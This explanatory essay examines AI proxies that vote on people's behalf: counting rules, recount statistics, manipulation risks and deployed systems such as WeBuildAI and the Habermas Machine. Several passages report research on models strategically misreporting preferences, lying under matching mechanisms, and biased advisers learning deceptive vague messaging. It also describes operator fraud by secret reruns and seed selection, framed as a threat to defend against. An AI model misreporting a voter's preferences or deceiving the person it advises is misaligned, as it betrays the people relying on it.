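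Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to group decisions in *From Debate to Decision* and call their approach conformal social choice. Three language models answer a multiple-choice question, see summaries of one another's reasoning and revise their answers over four rounds. In each round, every model gives a probability for each option. The method averages these probabilities and keeps all options above a cut-off set using earlier questions with known answers. If one option remains, the system acts on it. If several remain, a person chooses among them. If none remain, a person reviews the question.

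The guarantee is that, averaged over questions, the options remaining in any round fixed in advance include the correct one with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. When only one option remains, it may be right less than 95% of the time. The guarantee no longer holds if the system stops at the first round that leaves one option.

In tests on 4,158 questions, the models all agreed on a wrong answer 586 times, and the method flagged 81.9% of these cases. It also flagged 31.9% of the unanimous correct answers. For 93.8% of law questions, the method never narrowed the options to one. It used 12 model calls per question. A much simpler rule, which flagged any question where the leading option's average probability was below 0.95, flagged 79.4% of the unanimous wrong answers and 26.8% of the unanimous correct ones, but it provides no guarantee and no shortlist.

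This approach is hard to apply to the winner of an election. An operator can ask some voters to fill in their own ballots and use these to calibrate answers about pairs, but calibrating the winner would require many similar elections with both human and proxy ballots. But one result from Wang and colleagues needs no calibration. The leading option stays the same if its average probability exceeds the runner-up's by more than twice the average amount by which the models' probabilities can change. For example, when votes on two options are averaged, a lead of 52% to 48% is safe if the voters' shares change by less than two percentage points on average.

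### What a count should publish

An operator can also count every ballot and flag only the result, which avoids taking votes away from one camp. The flag should rest on published figures, starting with the winner's pairwise margins for Condorcet counting and the gaps in points for Borda. For Schulze, the figures should also include the difference between the weakest links in any cycle that decides the winner, because a few altered ballots changed the winner of Election 2 without reversing any majority.

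The margins don't show how much the proxies vary, so the operator should also repeat the whole count with fresh runs and publish the share of recounts that each option wins. Each recount has to follow the official procedure, including five-run majorities if the official result uses them. For Election 1 the notice might read: "A beat B by 52 votes to 48, using five runs per voter. A won 81% of 1,000 recounts, B won 8%, and the rest were ties." A share based on only 20 recounts would be very imprecise. Announcing the numbers of runs and recounts beforehand makes it harder to choose a favourable run.

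Close results take a surprisingly large number of recounts. Suppose two options share all the wins. After N recounts of an evenly balanced contest, an option's observed share has a standard error of 0.5/√N. With 100 recounts, the usual 95% margin of error is 9.8 percentage points, so an observed share of 52% is indistinguishable from a tie. Reducing the margin of error to 2 points takes

N = (1.96 × 0.5 / 0.02)² = 2,401 recounts

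Even this many recounts would often fail to confirm a real lead, because an option that wins 52% of recounts in the long run will win less than 52% in about half of such samples. The table gives the number of recounts needed for an 80% chance of telling the leader from a tie.

| Leader's long-run share of recounts | Recounts needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | about 4,900 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 60% | about 190 |
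| 70% | about 47 |

With 100 voters and five runs per voter, 4,900 recounts would take almost 2.5 million runs. Most operators would do better to report that the result is too close to call and use a tie-breaking procedure agreed in advance.

These figures hold only if the operator fixes the number of recounts beforehand. An operator who keeps checking and stops as soon as the lead looks convincing will declare a winner in a true tie far more than 5% of the time. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) provides a test that stays valid whenever the operator stops. It certifies that an option named in advance is the most frequent result. The number of samples it needs grows roughly with the inverse square of the lead, so a lead half as large needs about four times as many samples. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) instead tests whether an answer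 has an absolute majority, which is a stricter standard when three or more options can win.

Such protection can require many samples. At a 5% error level, a stopping rule that Mouzouni analyses needs at least 53, even if they all agree. Applied to recounts that split 52% to 48%, it would need about 73,000.

An approach that needs fewer model calls is to store several runs per voter and simulate recounts by drawing from them at random. This shows roughly how much the result varies. But 5,000 recounts simulated from the same five runs per voter are not independent, so they can't settle a contest as close as 52% to 48%.

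More recounts also do not reduce systematic error. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, show that simulated answers can give false precision. In one of their examples, the true average is 0.4 and the model's is 0.6. With a handful of simulated answers, the confidence interval is wide enough to include the true average, but from about 18 answers onwards it is too narrow to do so. They use questions with known human answers to find how many simulated answers an operator can use before the interval misses the truth too often.

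By this measure, GPT-4o was equivalent to about 58 human respondents on US opinion questions, the highest number among the eight models tested. On school mathematics questions, every model was equivalent to about 20 or fewer. A yes/no poll of 58 people has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, compared with 2 points for 2,401 people. An operator who publishes thousands of runs should therefore also publish how well the proxies' ballots match those of a sample of real voters.

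## Evidence on manipulation

A voter could manipulate an election that uses AI proxies by misstating preferences to the proxy, an organiser by choosing the wording of the prompt or the order of the options, and an operator by rerunning the proxies and keeping a preferred result. Only the operator's method depends on random error, because proxies that always gave the same answers would produce the same result on every rerun.

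### An operator who reruns the count

Suppose an operator wants A to win Election 1, where 55 voters rank A>B>C and 45 rank B>C>A. With one run per proxy and Mallows noise at φ = 0.25, A wins a Condorcet or Schulze count with a probability of about 0.227. If the operator counts N times in secret, the chance that A wins at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.227)^N

For ten counts this comes to about 0.92. The operator announces one of A's victories, and the public sees an ordinary narrow win. The table gives the chance of at least one A victory for two electorate sizes with the same proportions.

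| Secret counts | 100 voters | 1,000 voters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 2.4% |
| 5 | 72% | 11% |
| 10 | 92% | 22% |
| 20 | 99% | 39% |

With 10,000 voters, A's chance in a single count is so small that no realistic number of reruns would help.

A wins on the true ballots, but the same trick works against a correct result. If the operator takes the majority of five runs for each voter, B wins only about 8% of counts, but ten secret counts would still produce at least one B victory more than half the time.

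Choosing runs voter by voter is far more powerful than choosing among whole counts. Suppose the operator runs each proxy twice and, whenever the two ballots differ on A and B, keeps the one that puts A higher. Every ballot counted would still be a genuine answer from the model. The chance of a ballot with A above B rises from 80% to 96% among A's supporters and from 8.6% to 16.4% among B's. A then gets about 60% of the votes, and the fraud becomes more reliable as the electorate grows. Keeping the ballots that put B higher would instead give B about 64%.

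### Fixing the procedure in advance

The obvious defence is to leave the operator nothing to choose. The operator publishes the model version, the prompt, the seed (the number that starts the random generator), the number of runs per voter and the method of combining them before the count, and every run afterwards. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, a benchmark from June 2026, also fixes the tie-breaking order, the length limit for answers and the program that extracts a ballot from the model's text. If an answer contains several inconsistent final ballots, the program treats it as invalid. Without such a rule, somebody would have to decide which ballot to count, perhaps after seeing the totals.

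Outsiders can check the whole count by repeating it only if the operator runs an open model on software that removes numerical differences between runs. If the operator uses a commercial service, publishing the runs proves little unless someone else, such as the model's provider, can confirm that none is missing.

The operator can also try ten seeds in private and commit to the best one for A, which gives A the same 92% chance of winning as ten secret counts. A public lottery could prevent this by drawing the seed after the voters' information and all other settings are final. The operator must also commit to accepting the result, since it could otherwise claim a technical fault and start again.

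Publishing the runs with voters' names lets everyone see how each person's proxy voted, so a vote buyer can check whether a proxy voted as paid for. Without any identifier, though, voters can't check that their own runs are in the count.

*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) tested how language models behave as biased advisers. It specified its analysis in advance, yet the analysis produced a confident but false classification of the models. None of its internal checks could have caught the error. The researchers found it by scoring the models' raw output directly, which is a good reason to publish the raw text of every run alongside the extracted ballots.

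### An organiser who chooses the prompt

Fixing the prompt in advance doesn't prevent manipulation if the organiser has already chosen one that favours an option. A prompt could reverse A's majority on the exact ballots of Election 1 by making only one in nine of the proxies for A's supporters put B first.

The organiser could exploit models' sensitivity to presentation, since Yang and colleagues found that the order of the options changed language models' votes. Shuffling the options before each run prevents manipulation through their order, but not through the wording or the documents that a proxy may read. Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (2026) reports an experiment during Japan's general election of February 2026. Five models from three companies overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party to voter profiles with left-leaning policy positions.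 The researchers attribute this to the sources that the models could access. Nobody had arranged this, but an organiser who chose the sources could produce a similar effect on purpose.

An organiser can also manipulate an election through the list of options, and the counting rules respond differently. On the exact ballots of Election 1, Borda elects B with 145 points to A's 110. Suppose the organiser adds A′, a near-copy of A that every voter ranks just below A. The Borda totals become 210 for A, 190 for B, 110 for A′ and 90 for C, so A wins. The copy gives A an extra point on every ballot, while B gains one only from voters who rank it above A. Under Condorcet and Schulze counting, A wins with or without the copy. Proxies make this manipulation easier because they can rank a long list of proposals, including near-duplicates, without fatigue.

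### Strategic voters and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A voter can sometimes get a better result by reporting a false ranking. In Election 2, 17 voters rank A>B>C, 13 rank C>A>B and 10 rank B>C>A, and the Schulze method elects A. If five of the last group report C>B>A instead, they weaken B's majority over C just as the five proxy errors did earlier, and the Schulze method elects C, which all ten prefer to A. The group could not elect C under Borda, because even if all ten put C first, C would get 46 points and A would still win with 47.

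The comparison is reversed in Election 1. Under Borda, A's supporters can overturn B's victory if 36 of them falsely rank B last, which cuts B's total to 109 points against A's 110. Under Schulze, B's supporters can't stop A from winning, because they already rank A last and the other 55 voters rank A first.

Neither rule is immune to manipulation, and any other ranked rule would have the same problem. A rule is strategy-proof if no voter can ever gain by reporting a false ranking, whatever the other ballots are. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that a rule that involves no chance and can elect at least three different options is strategy-proof only if it is dictatorial, meaning that it always elects one particular voter's favourite (Birrell and Pass, 2011, *Approximately Strategy-Proof Voting*).

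Allan Gibbard extended the result to randomised rules in 1977. A randomised rule can be strategy-proof only if it amounts to a lottery over unilateral rules, which depend on a single voter's ballot, and duple rules, which can elect only two options. Random dictator is one such lottery. Another draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them.

These lotteries give voters no reason to misreport their preferences, but they only roughly imitate ordinary voting rules. *Can Approximation Circumvent Gibbard-Satterthwaite?* examines how closely strategy-proof lotteries can imitate rules that score the options. According to Birrell and Pass, the paper's lottery for plurality voting with four candidates elects someone whose expected number of first-place votes is only two-thirds of the plurality winner's.

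Voters can still have an incentive to lie when they are uncertain about the other ballots. *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (2014) considers voters who regard everyone else's ballot as an independent draw from the same distribution. Suppose there are three or more candidates, and a rule treats voters alike and meets a very weak condition about respecting unanimous votes. If the rule also makes truthfulness optimal under all such beliefs, it must be close to random dictator.

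### Noise added on purpose

Birrell and Pass avoid these impossibility results by allowing small gains from manipulation. They call a rule ε-strategy-proof if a false ballot never raises a voter's expected utility by more than ε, where utilities run from 0 to 1. They then turn any ordinary rule into one that meets this standard.

1. Count the ballots with the original rule.
2. For each option j, find d_j, the smallest number of ballots that would have to change for j to win. The current winner has d = 0.
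3. Give each option the weight max(1 − ξd_j, 0), where ξ = ε / (k(k + 1 + ε)) and k is the number of options.
4. Draw the winner at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.

Changing one ballot changes each d_j by at most 1, and so each weight by at most ξ. The formula for ξ ensures that no option's probability then changes by more than ε/k, which limits the voter's gain to ε. An option that is more than 1/ξ ballots from winning has zero probability of being chosen.

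In a very large election, this has almost no drawback. In Birrell and Pass's example with 100 million voters, three options and ε = 0.001, their rule never elects an option that is more than 12,500 ballots from winning.

The added noise affects a small election much more. On the exact ballots of Election 1, the Schulze method elects A. B would need six changed ballots to win, and C would need 34. Even with the generous tolerance of ε = 0.1, the noise would elect A 37% of the time, B 36% and C 27%, although every voter prefers B to C. A better design cannot remove the problem entirely, because they also prove that only Gibbard's simple lotteries remain if ε shrinks faster than 1/n as the number of voters n grows.

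Groups are harder to deter than individuals. For a group of t voters, the rule limits the members' combined gain to t²ε. At ε = 0.001, the limit for a group of 1,000 is 1,000, which is the most its members could gain under any rule.

### Why accidental noise gives no such protection

A noisy proxy and a counting rule together form a randomised voting rule, so Gibbard's theorem applies to the combination. Sampling noise can't make Schulze or Borda fully strategy-proof, but it could in principle make them approximately strategy-proof. If every ballot were certain to carry some minimum amount of independent noise, the chance that one voter's report decided a pairwise comparison would shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of voters.

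Birrell and Pass's noise has a known size for every possible set of ballots, but nobody sets a minimum for a model's noise, which may almost vanish. Claude's votes in the test on US voters, for example, hardly varied between runs. With proxies that consistent, a strategic voter has nearly as much influence as in an election without noise.

Under Condorcet and Schulze counting, accidental noise can give voters a reason to lie that doesn't exist with exact ballots. On an exact ballot, a voter who ranks A above B adds one vote to A's side of that comparison, however low B is ranked. With Mallows noise at φ = 0.25, a voter who prefers A>B>C can raise the share of runs that put A above B from 80% to 91.4% by reporting A>C>B. In the noisy Election 1, if 19 of A's 55 supporters exaggerated their dislike of B this way, A's expected votes against B would rise from 47.9 to 50.

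The protection also depends on nobody knowing or repeating the random draw. If the operator publishes the seed while voters can still edit their descriptions, a voter with access to the model can test different wordings and see which ballot each produces. The seed should therefore stay unknown until the descriptions are final, which is another argument for the public lottery.

A service that lets people preview a ballot and request another has the same weakness. In Election 2, a voter might truthfully report B>C>A but prefer to submit C>B>A. At φ = 0.25, the proxy returns that ballot in about 15% of runs. Within ten attempts, the voter has an 81% chance of seeing it at least once and can then approve it without having lied to the proxy. The service would prevent this if it let voters correct their descriptions and then produced the ballot in one final run that they couldn't repeat.

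### Which counting rules are easier to manipulate

The theorems show that opportunities for manipulation exist, but not how often they arise or how hard they are to find. *Learning to Manipulate under Limited Information* (Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, 2024) trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to find such opportunities. Each network controlled one voter in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. It received that voter's utilities and limited information about the other ballots, such as the winner of each head-to-head comparison, and chose a ranking to submit. All other voters were sincere. The score was the voter's gain in expected utility over a sincere ballot, as a share of the utility gap between the voter's best and worst candidates.

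Borda was highly manipulable, even by neural networks that knew only who won each head-to-head matchup. Black's method, which uses Borda when there is no Condorcet winner, was too. Learning to manipulate Borda took smaller networks than learning to manipulate Stable Voting, a Condorcet method. Instant runoff, the single-winner form of STV, was hard for the networks to manipulate, although a manipulator who knew every ballot could gain quite a lot.

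Minimax and Split Cycle were the least manipulable of the eight rules. Minimax picks the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest, and Split Cycle ignores the weakest majority in every cycle. When the simulated voters preferred candidates who were close to them in a two-dimensional space, even the best networks could not learn to manipulate either rule profitably.

Borda's vulnerability to strategic voting and its stability under random error both come from the way it awards points. Suppose a voter ranks A first and B second among six options. A sincere Borda ballot puts A one point ahead of B, and moving B to last place increases the gap to five points. In a majority comparison, the sincere ballot already gives A its full vote against B, so moving B down adds nothing. A strategic voter moves B to last place on purpose, and like-minded voters shift points in the same direction. Mallows noise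 at φ = 0.25 drops the second of six options to last place in only about 0.3% of runs, and errors on other ballots partly offset it. An operator who chooses Borda for its stability under random error therefore takes on a greater risk of strategic voting.

Holliday and colleagues did not test the Schulze method. With three options and no tied margins, it always elects the same winner as Minimax and Split Cycle, so it is equally resistant to manipulation. With more options, Schulze always chooses from the Split Cycle winners, which suggests but doesn't guarantee the same resistance. Stable Voting also chooses from the Split Cycle winners, and it was barely manipulable with 11 voters but more so with 10. An even number of voters allows tied comparisons, and in those cases Stable Voting produces fewer tied elections than Minimax, which gives a single voter more power.

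The experiments do not cover elections in which everyone votes strategically, or manipulation by organised groups, which a company running thousands of proxies could coordinate. Single-voter manipulation matters mainly in committees and other small elections, because one ballot rarely decides a large one.

### Whether language models vote strategically

A strategic voter who uses a language model may not need to work out a false ranking, because the voter could state true preferences and tell the proxy to get the best available result. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* provides a way to test how well models would do this. The model votes in an election with four other voters and three to five options. The prompt contains the model's assigned preferences, the other ballots, the counting rule and the tie-breaking order. A program then tries every ballot the model could have submitted,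 at most 120 rankings, and identifies those that produce a better winner than the sincere ballot does.

The benchmark has 600 elections under plurality, Borda, approval voting, instant runoff and Copeland. A false ballot can help in exactly half of them, so the test measures whether a model votes honestly when lying can't help, as well as whether it finds a useful false ballot when one exists. Depending on which of four prompts it gets, the model is asked to vote sincerely, asked to get the best winner, reminded that honest voting matters, or cast as an expert in voting theory. A full test of four models would produce 9,600 answers.

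The benchmark has no published model results yet. It reports exact baselines, including one for a voter who picks a valid ballot at random. The table covers the elections in which a false ballot can help.

| Rule | Random ballots that improve the result | Average gain from the best ballot, in places |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | 12.8% | 1.32 |
| Approval | 18.7% | 1.10 |
| Copeland | 21.7% | 1.25 |
| Plurality | 26.9% | 1.32 |
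| Instant runoff | 29.9% | 1.32 |

Borda's low figure means that few of the possible ballots succeed as manipulations in these elections. The neural-network experiments measured how much a manipulator can learn to gain on average, so the two results don't conflict. The benchmark doesn't cover Schulze, and it includes equal numbers of manipulable elections for every rule, so it can't show which rule can be manipulated most often.

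The closest experiment with model results concerns matching, such as assigning pupils to schools. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) gave GPT and Gemini agents preferences and had them submit rankings under five mechanisms. The agents ranked truthfully close to 100% of the time in most settings under deferred acceptance and random serial dictatorship, where a false ranking can't help them. They often misreported under the Boston mechanism, where an agent can gain by not ranking a popular first choice at the top. The agents were also more truthful than human subjects had been in comparable experiments.

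The agents sometimes lied even under mechanisms where lying can't help. Under top trading cycles, another such mechanism, Gemini's truth-telling rate was mostly between 70% and 90%. Averaged over all the mechanisms, agents told the truth 58% of the time when the task was about jobs and 62% when it was about schools or nurseries, although the underlying problem was identical. An operator therefore can't assume that proxies will rank sincerely just because the rule gives them no reason to lie.

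*Truthful AI Advisors* tested eight models as advisers whose interests differed from those of the person they advised. Without further guidance, the models stated the true value plus their own bias, so a listener who knew the bias could subtract it. When the prompt specified how many vague categories a strategic adviser would use, the reasoning models could work out the right categories. The strongest did so in 84% to 99% of its messages, while the models without reasoning never did. The honest approach was more profitable in this setup, so the experiment doesn't show what the models would do if deception were more profitable.

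Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues (2026), in *PoliticalSim*, had 100 simulated voters vote, showed them the totals and had them vote again. Under plurality, the second prompt also explained wasted votes, permitted strategic voting and named the likely winner, so any change between the two rounds could come from the poll or from the advice in the prompt. *Trembling toward Duverger* (2026) proves that typical plurality elections settle on two candidates after a single round of strategic revisions in response to a poll. Neither work covers Schulze or Borda.

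Some models may still lack the knowledge to manipulate a ranked vote well. In *Social Choice Quiz Results*, Peters (2026) asked models 25 questions about voting theory, beginning with the properties of the Borda count. In February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 20 correctly and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 5. Newer models would probably do better.

### How much people tell their proxies

A voter can also influence a proxy by staying silent. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, analyse this choice with a game between two people. Each person has a preference θ, a point on a line, and reveals a share α of the relevant information to an AI representative. The representative starts from a default view μ of what people in general want. On average it then reports

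λ(α)θ + (1 − λ(α))μ

where λ rises from 0 to 1 as the person reveals more. The group's decision is the average of the two reports. Each person wants a decision close to their own θ but also bears a cost that grows with α.

In equilibrium, people on opposite sides of the default reveal more than people on the same side, because opponents compete to keep the decision from moving away from them, while allies each rely on the other to explain. The case of two people who are each 3 units from the default can be solved by hand with the simple functions from Chen and colleagues' numerical examples.

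| Preferences relative to the default | Share each reveals | Group decision | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and −3 | 89% | 0 | 0 |
| 3 and 3 | 67% | 2 | 3 |

The two allies end up with a decision neither wanted, a third of the way back towards the model's default, so silence causes systematic error here. Someone whose views are already close to the default can even do better through representatives than by taking part directly, because the other person's representative concedes too easily.

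Chen and colleagues also find that nobody ever reveals everything, but this follows from their assumption that full disclosure has an infinite cost. In their model, people can withhold information but can't lie, and there are no ranked ballots. The model still suggests a problem for large elections. If the decision averaged n people instead of two, each person's influence would shrink in proportion. With the same functions, and with preferences 3 units from the default, nobody would gain by being the first to reveal anything once n reached 18.

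## Systems that have counted predicted rankings

Two well-documented systems have counted predicted rankings of particular people using a rule discussed here. The food-donation project in Pittsburgh used Borda, and the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built to write statements that a group can agree on, used Schulze. In both systems people usually made the final choice from a shortlist, so random error could do the most harm by keeping a good option off the list.

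### How the food-donation models learned

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked for a year with donors, recipients, volunteers and staff of 412 Food Rescue. In the first session, participants compared 40 to 50 random pairs of possible recipients. Thirteen of them later answered another 50 to 100 questions to retrain their models.

Each model gives a recipient a score, β · x, where x lists the facts about the recipient and β holds the person's weights for those facts. The model assumes that people see each score with normally distributed error and choose the recipient whose score looks higher. Fitting the model means finding the weights that best explain the person's answers. Lee and colleagues also tried neural networks and decision trees, but the weighted sum predicted best.

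Fifteen participants also wrote scoring rules by hand, compared them with the learned model and chose one of the two to vote for them. Ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rules. The director of one recipient organisation chose his rules although they matched only 76% of his answers, compared with 90% for the learned model. He thought that policy should follow from principles and didn't trust his own case-by-case answers. A staff member found that comparing pairs made her think about travel time, while writing rules led her to favour poorer neighbourhoods. Judging which of her two models is wrong requires deciding which method better reflects what she really wants.

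### Accuracy and voting weights

Kahng and colleagues put the models' accuracy at about 90%, but the person-by-person average was lower. On 50 new pairs per person, the models learned for 14 participants matched an average of 83% of their answers, with a range from 56% to 94%. The average would have been only 86% even if everyone had used the higher-scoring of their two models.

This difference matters for the choice of counting rule. If the errors follow a Mallows model, 83% accuracy corresponds to a φ of about 0.2 if the tested options are next to each other in the ranking, or 0.4 if they are two places apart. Both values exceed 0.127, the level at which noise reverses A's majority in Election 1. At 90% accuracy, whether φ exceeds 0.127 depends on which of the two distances is assumed.

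The participants also decided how much each group's vote should count. All but one thought the weights should depend on people's roles, and the system used the average of their suggestions. The accuracy figures below cover only two staff members, five recipients, five volunteers and two donors.

| Group | Models in the count | Share of votes | Votes per model, out of 100 | Accuracy, learned models | Accuracy, hand-written rules |
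|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 3 | 46% | 15.3 | 92% | 77% |
| Recipients | 8 | 24% | 3.0 | 85% | 78% |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 3.2 | 77% | 82% |
| Donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8 | 82% | 68% |

These weights make the result more sensitive to individual errors. If one employee's model ranks a recipient ten places too low, the recipient loses more points than if all six donors' models made the same mistake. If errors are independent and similar in size, the weighted count of 23 models is about as noisy as an equally weighted count of 12. However, the two employees tested had some of the most accurate learned models.

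These mistakes are systematic, since a fitted model gives the same answers on every run. Chance did affect the fitting, because different random questions would have produced somewhat different weights. Refitting each model on random subsets of the answers would show how much the final ranking depends on which questions were asked. Outsiders would need permission to do this, because the data are not public, according to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), which used a version with 19 participants and 45 answers each.

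### Borda in the donation system

Lee and colleagues chose Borda because it is fairly simple and because Kahng and colleagues had proved a guarantee for it with noisy predictions. They also asked participants about it. Five liked that every organisation received a score, and four called the method democratic or compared it to familiar elections. But three had trouble thinking of any alternative, so the answers are better evidence that people accepted Borda than that they preferred it to a majority rule.

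For each donation, the system ranked the eligible recipients and showed a dispatcher the top twelve, with their Borda scores and average position in each group's rankings. The list often left out every group's first choice, which is typical of Borda because it tends to favour compromises. Seven participants asked to see those first choices too. Participants also noticed that the suggested recipients could be similar. An error that swaps two similar organisations within the list does little harm, particularly if the dispatcher looks beyond the first name.

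Lee and colleagues ran the system on 1,760 past donations and compared its choices with those of the dispatchers.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Predicted votes |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (Gini index, 0 = equal) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations to the half of recipients that got least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

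So the system could spread donations more evenly without longer journeys. But choosing recipients at random would have produced an even lower Gini index, 32, so equality alone is little evidence that the count reflected people's preferences. Testing that would require asking the stakeholders to rank the recipients for a sample of these donations and counting their real ballots by the same rule.

Lee and colleagues thought strategic answers were unlikely to benefit whoever gave them, since the same model votes on many donations that nobody can foresee. This is a good reason to doubt that lies aimed at one decision would work, but it applies less to a recipient organisation that consistently favours organisations of its own size, because that preference would help it repeatedly.

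### What became of the system

The plan in 2019 was to deploy the system and study its long-term effects. 412 Food Rescue now uses a tool called Suggested Nonprofits, which seems to work differently. According to Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing data for fairer food distribution*, an account by the makers of the dispatch software, the tool removes recipients that are closed or can't take the food. It then gives higher places on the list to organisations that are nearby or have waited longest for a donation. The account credits research with Min Kyung Lee, the first author of *WeBuildAI*, but doesn't describe personal models or a vote.

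The tool also leaves out data on local food insecurity because coverage is uneven across the regions it serves. Many participants in the original project had given considerable weight to poverty, income and access to food.

Ridge reports in *People over algorithms* that the number of donations to the quarter of sites receiving the fewest has doubled since the tool's launch. This result comes from the simpler ranking. In his university lecture *Social Choice and AI*, Procaccia (2026) presented the voting system he had helped design, but the performance figures still came from the historical data. The predicted votes may therefore never have directed regular deliveries, although the research clearly influenced the tool that does.

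### How the Habermas Machine counts predictions

The candidates in the Habermas Machine's election are pieces of text. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of the system with small groups in the United Kingdom, usually of five people. The groups discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

1. Each person privately writes an opinion, on average 65 words long.
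2. A language model writes many candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model, the personalised reward model, predicts how much each person would like each candidate. Sorting these scores gives a predicted ranking for every person.
4. The Schulze method combines the predicted rankings.
5. The participants rank the leading candidates themselves, and a second Schulze count picks the winner.
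6. They criticise the winner in writing, and the machine repeats the process to produce a revised statement.

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) specifies that people rank the top four candidate statements in step 5. It also stresses that the first count uses preferences the machine infers rather than ones people state. The second count only partly corrects for this, because people can't vote for a statement that the first count removed.

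Tessler and colleagues wanted a rule under which very similar statements would not split the vote. Schulze has this property, called independence of clones. It is useful here because a language model that writes many drafts for the same group is likely to produce near-copies. Under Borda, adding a near-copy can change the winner, as the example with A′ showed.

### What the human trials found

In one experiment, 75 groups compared the machine's statement with one written by a group member whom the researchers had trained as a mediator and offered a bonus for winning. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. They saw only one machine statement per question, so the machine had chosen it using only predicted rankings.

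In three further sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average, but didn't change in groups that only read one another's opinions. A virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to represent the British population, produced similar results.

The winning statements gave weight to minority opinions even though Schulze is a majority rule. Minority opinions made up 29% of the total and had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, measured by where the text fell on a scale between the two sides. Their weight rose to 0.36 after the critiques. A statement can include a minority's concerns in its wording, a kind of division that usually isn't possible with a candidate for office.

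These results are good evidence that the whole process works, but much weaker evidence about the predicted ballots, because the language model might write candidates so good that almost any of them would beat a human mediator's statement. Tessler and colleagues examined how much the reward model contributed. They also found that their specially trained system, built on the older Chinchilla model, outperformed a prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro. Neither comparison tests whether the same candidate would win if the ballots were predicted again.

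### Would the same statement win again?

The main results of the *Science* article don't include a test of the winner's stability, and none of its four research questions concerns it, though the article leaves many technical details to a supplement. Such a test would have to keep the candidate statements fixed, because if the machine starts again from the opinions, it writes new statements, which may not include the old winner.

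With fixed candidates, the remaining risk comes from errors in the predicted rankings, and five voters are too few to average them out. Suppose, for illustration, that each prediction about a pair of statements has an independent 10% chance of being wrong.

| True division of the group | Chance that the predicted majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 0.9% |
| 4 to 1 | 4.7% |
| 3 to 2 | 22.5% |

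A reversed majority of 3 to 2 may not matter much if the two statements are nearly identical, but it matters more if the error removes from the top four the only statement that acknowledges a minority's view.

Tessler and colleagues suggest that the method could in theory serve hundreds of people, although they tested groups of at most five. Larger groups would average out independent errors but not shared ones. Shared errors are plausible because one reward model makes all the predictions. For instance, if the model overrates long statements, it could do so on every ballot.

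Unlike most studies of proxies, the experiments had participants rank statements after the machine had predicted how each person would rank them. Comparing the predicted and actual rankings would show how accurate the predictions were on the shortlist, but not whether the machine had wrongly eliminated good statements. To check that, researchers would have to add a few randomly chosen eliminated statements to the ones people rank.

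*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes the machine's procedure as a simulated election. The comparison fits the counting, but the machine predicts the ballots instead of collecting them from voters, so a recount would check only the arithmetic, not whether the predictions were right.

### AI delegates that report back

In the Habermas Machine, people write opinions and critiques for every question. Habermolt, a public platform that researchers launched in 2026, gives more of this work to AI agents. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, each agent learns a person's views, deliberates with the other agents without that person present, and then returns to the person for correction. *HABERMOLT* presents the public deployment as a way to study this delegation.

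Letting users correct their agents could reduce systematic error, since a user who sees an agent repeat a misunderstanding can correct it. It helps less with random error, because a user who sees one acceptable answer can't tell whether the agent would give it in 99 runs out of 100 or in only 60. The platform would have to show users several runs, or at least warn them when the runs disagree.

Delegates in online organisations and at shareholder meetings often vote on yes/no proposals. Schulze and Borda give the same result on a yes/no vote, so even a complete record of such votes would not help in choosing between the two methods.

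### What a useful log would contain

A system in use can show that predicted voting is feasible and that people accept it, and held-out choices can show how accurate the predictions are. To separate random from systematic error, an operator also needs at least two independent runs per voter and a matching ballot from the voter. Let h be the average share of pairs on which a run disagrees with the voter, and d the share on which the two runs disagree with each other. Whenever the runs disagree about a pair, exactly one of them is wrong, so

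share of pairs that both runs get wrong = h − d/2

For the learned models in Pittsburgh, h = 17% and d = 0, so both runs get the same 17% of pairs wrong. A language model with the same accuracy might have d = 20%. Both its runs would then be wrong on only 7% of pairs, so repeated sampling could help the language model but not the learned models.

Some of the disagreement may come from the voter's own inconsistency. One volunteer in Pittsburgh realised that she had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and decided while writing her rules that size shouldn't matter. An operator can measure this inconsistency by asking a sample of voters the same questions twice. Otherwise, the operator would blame the proxy for all of the disagreement.
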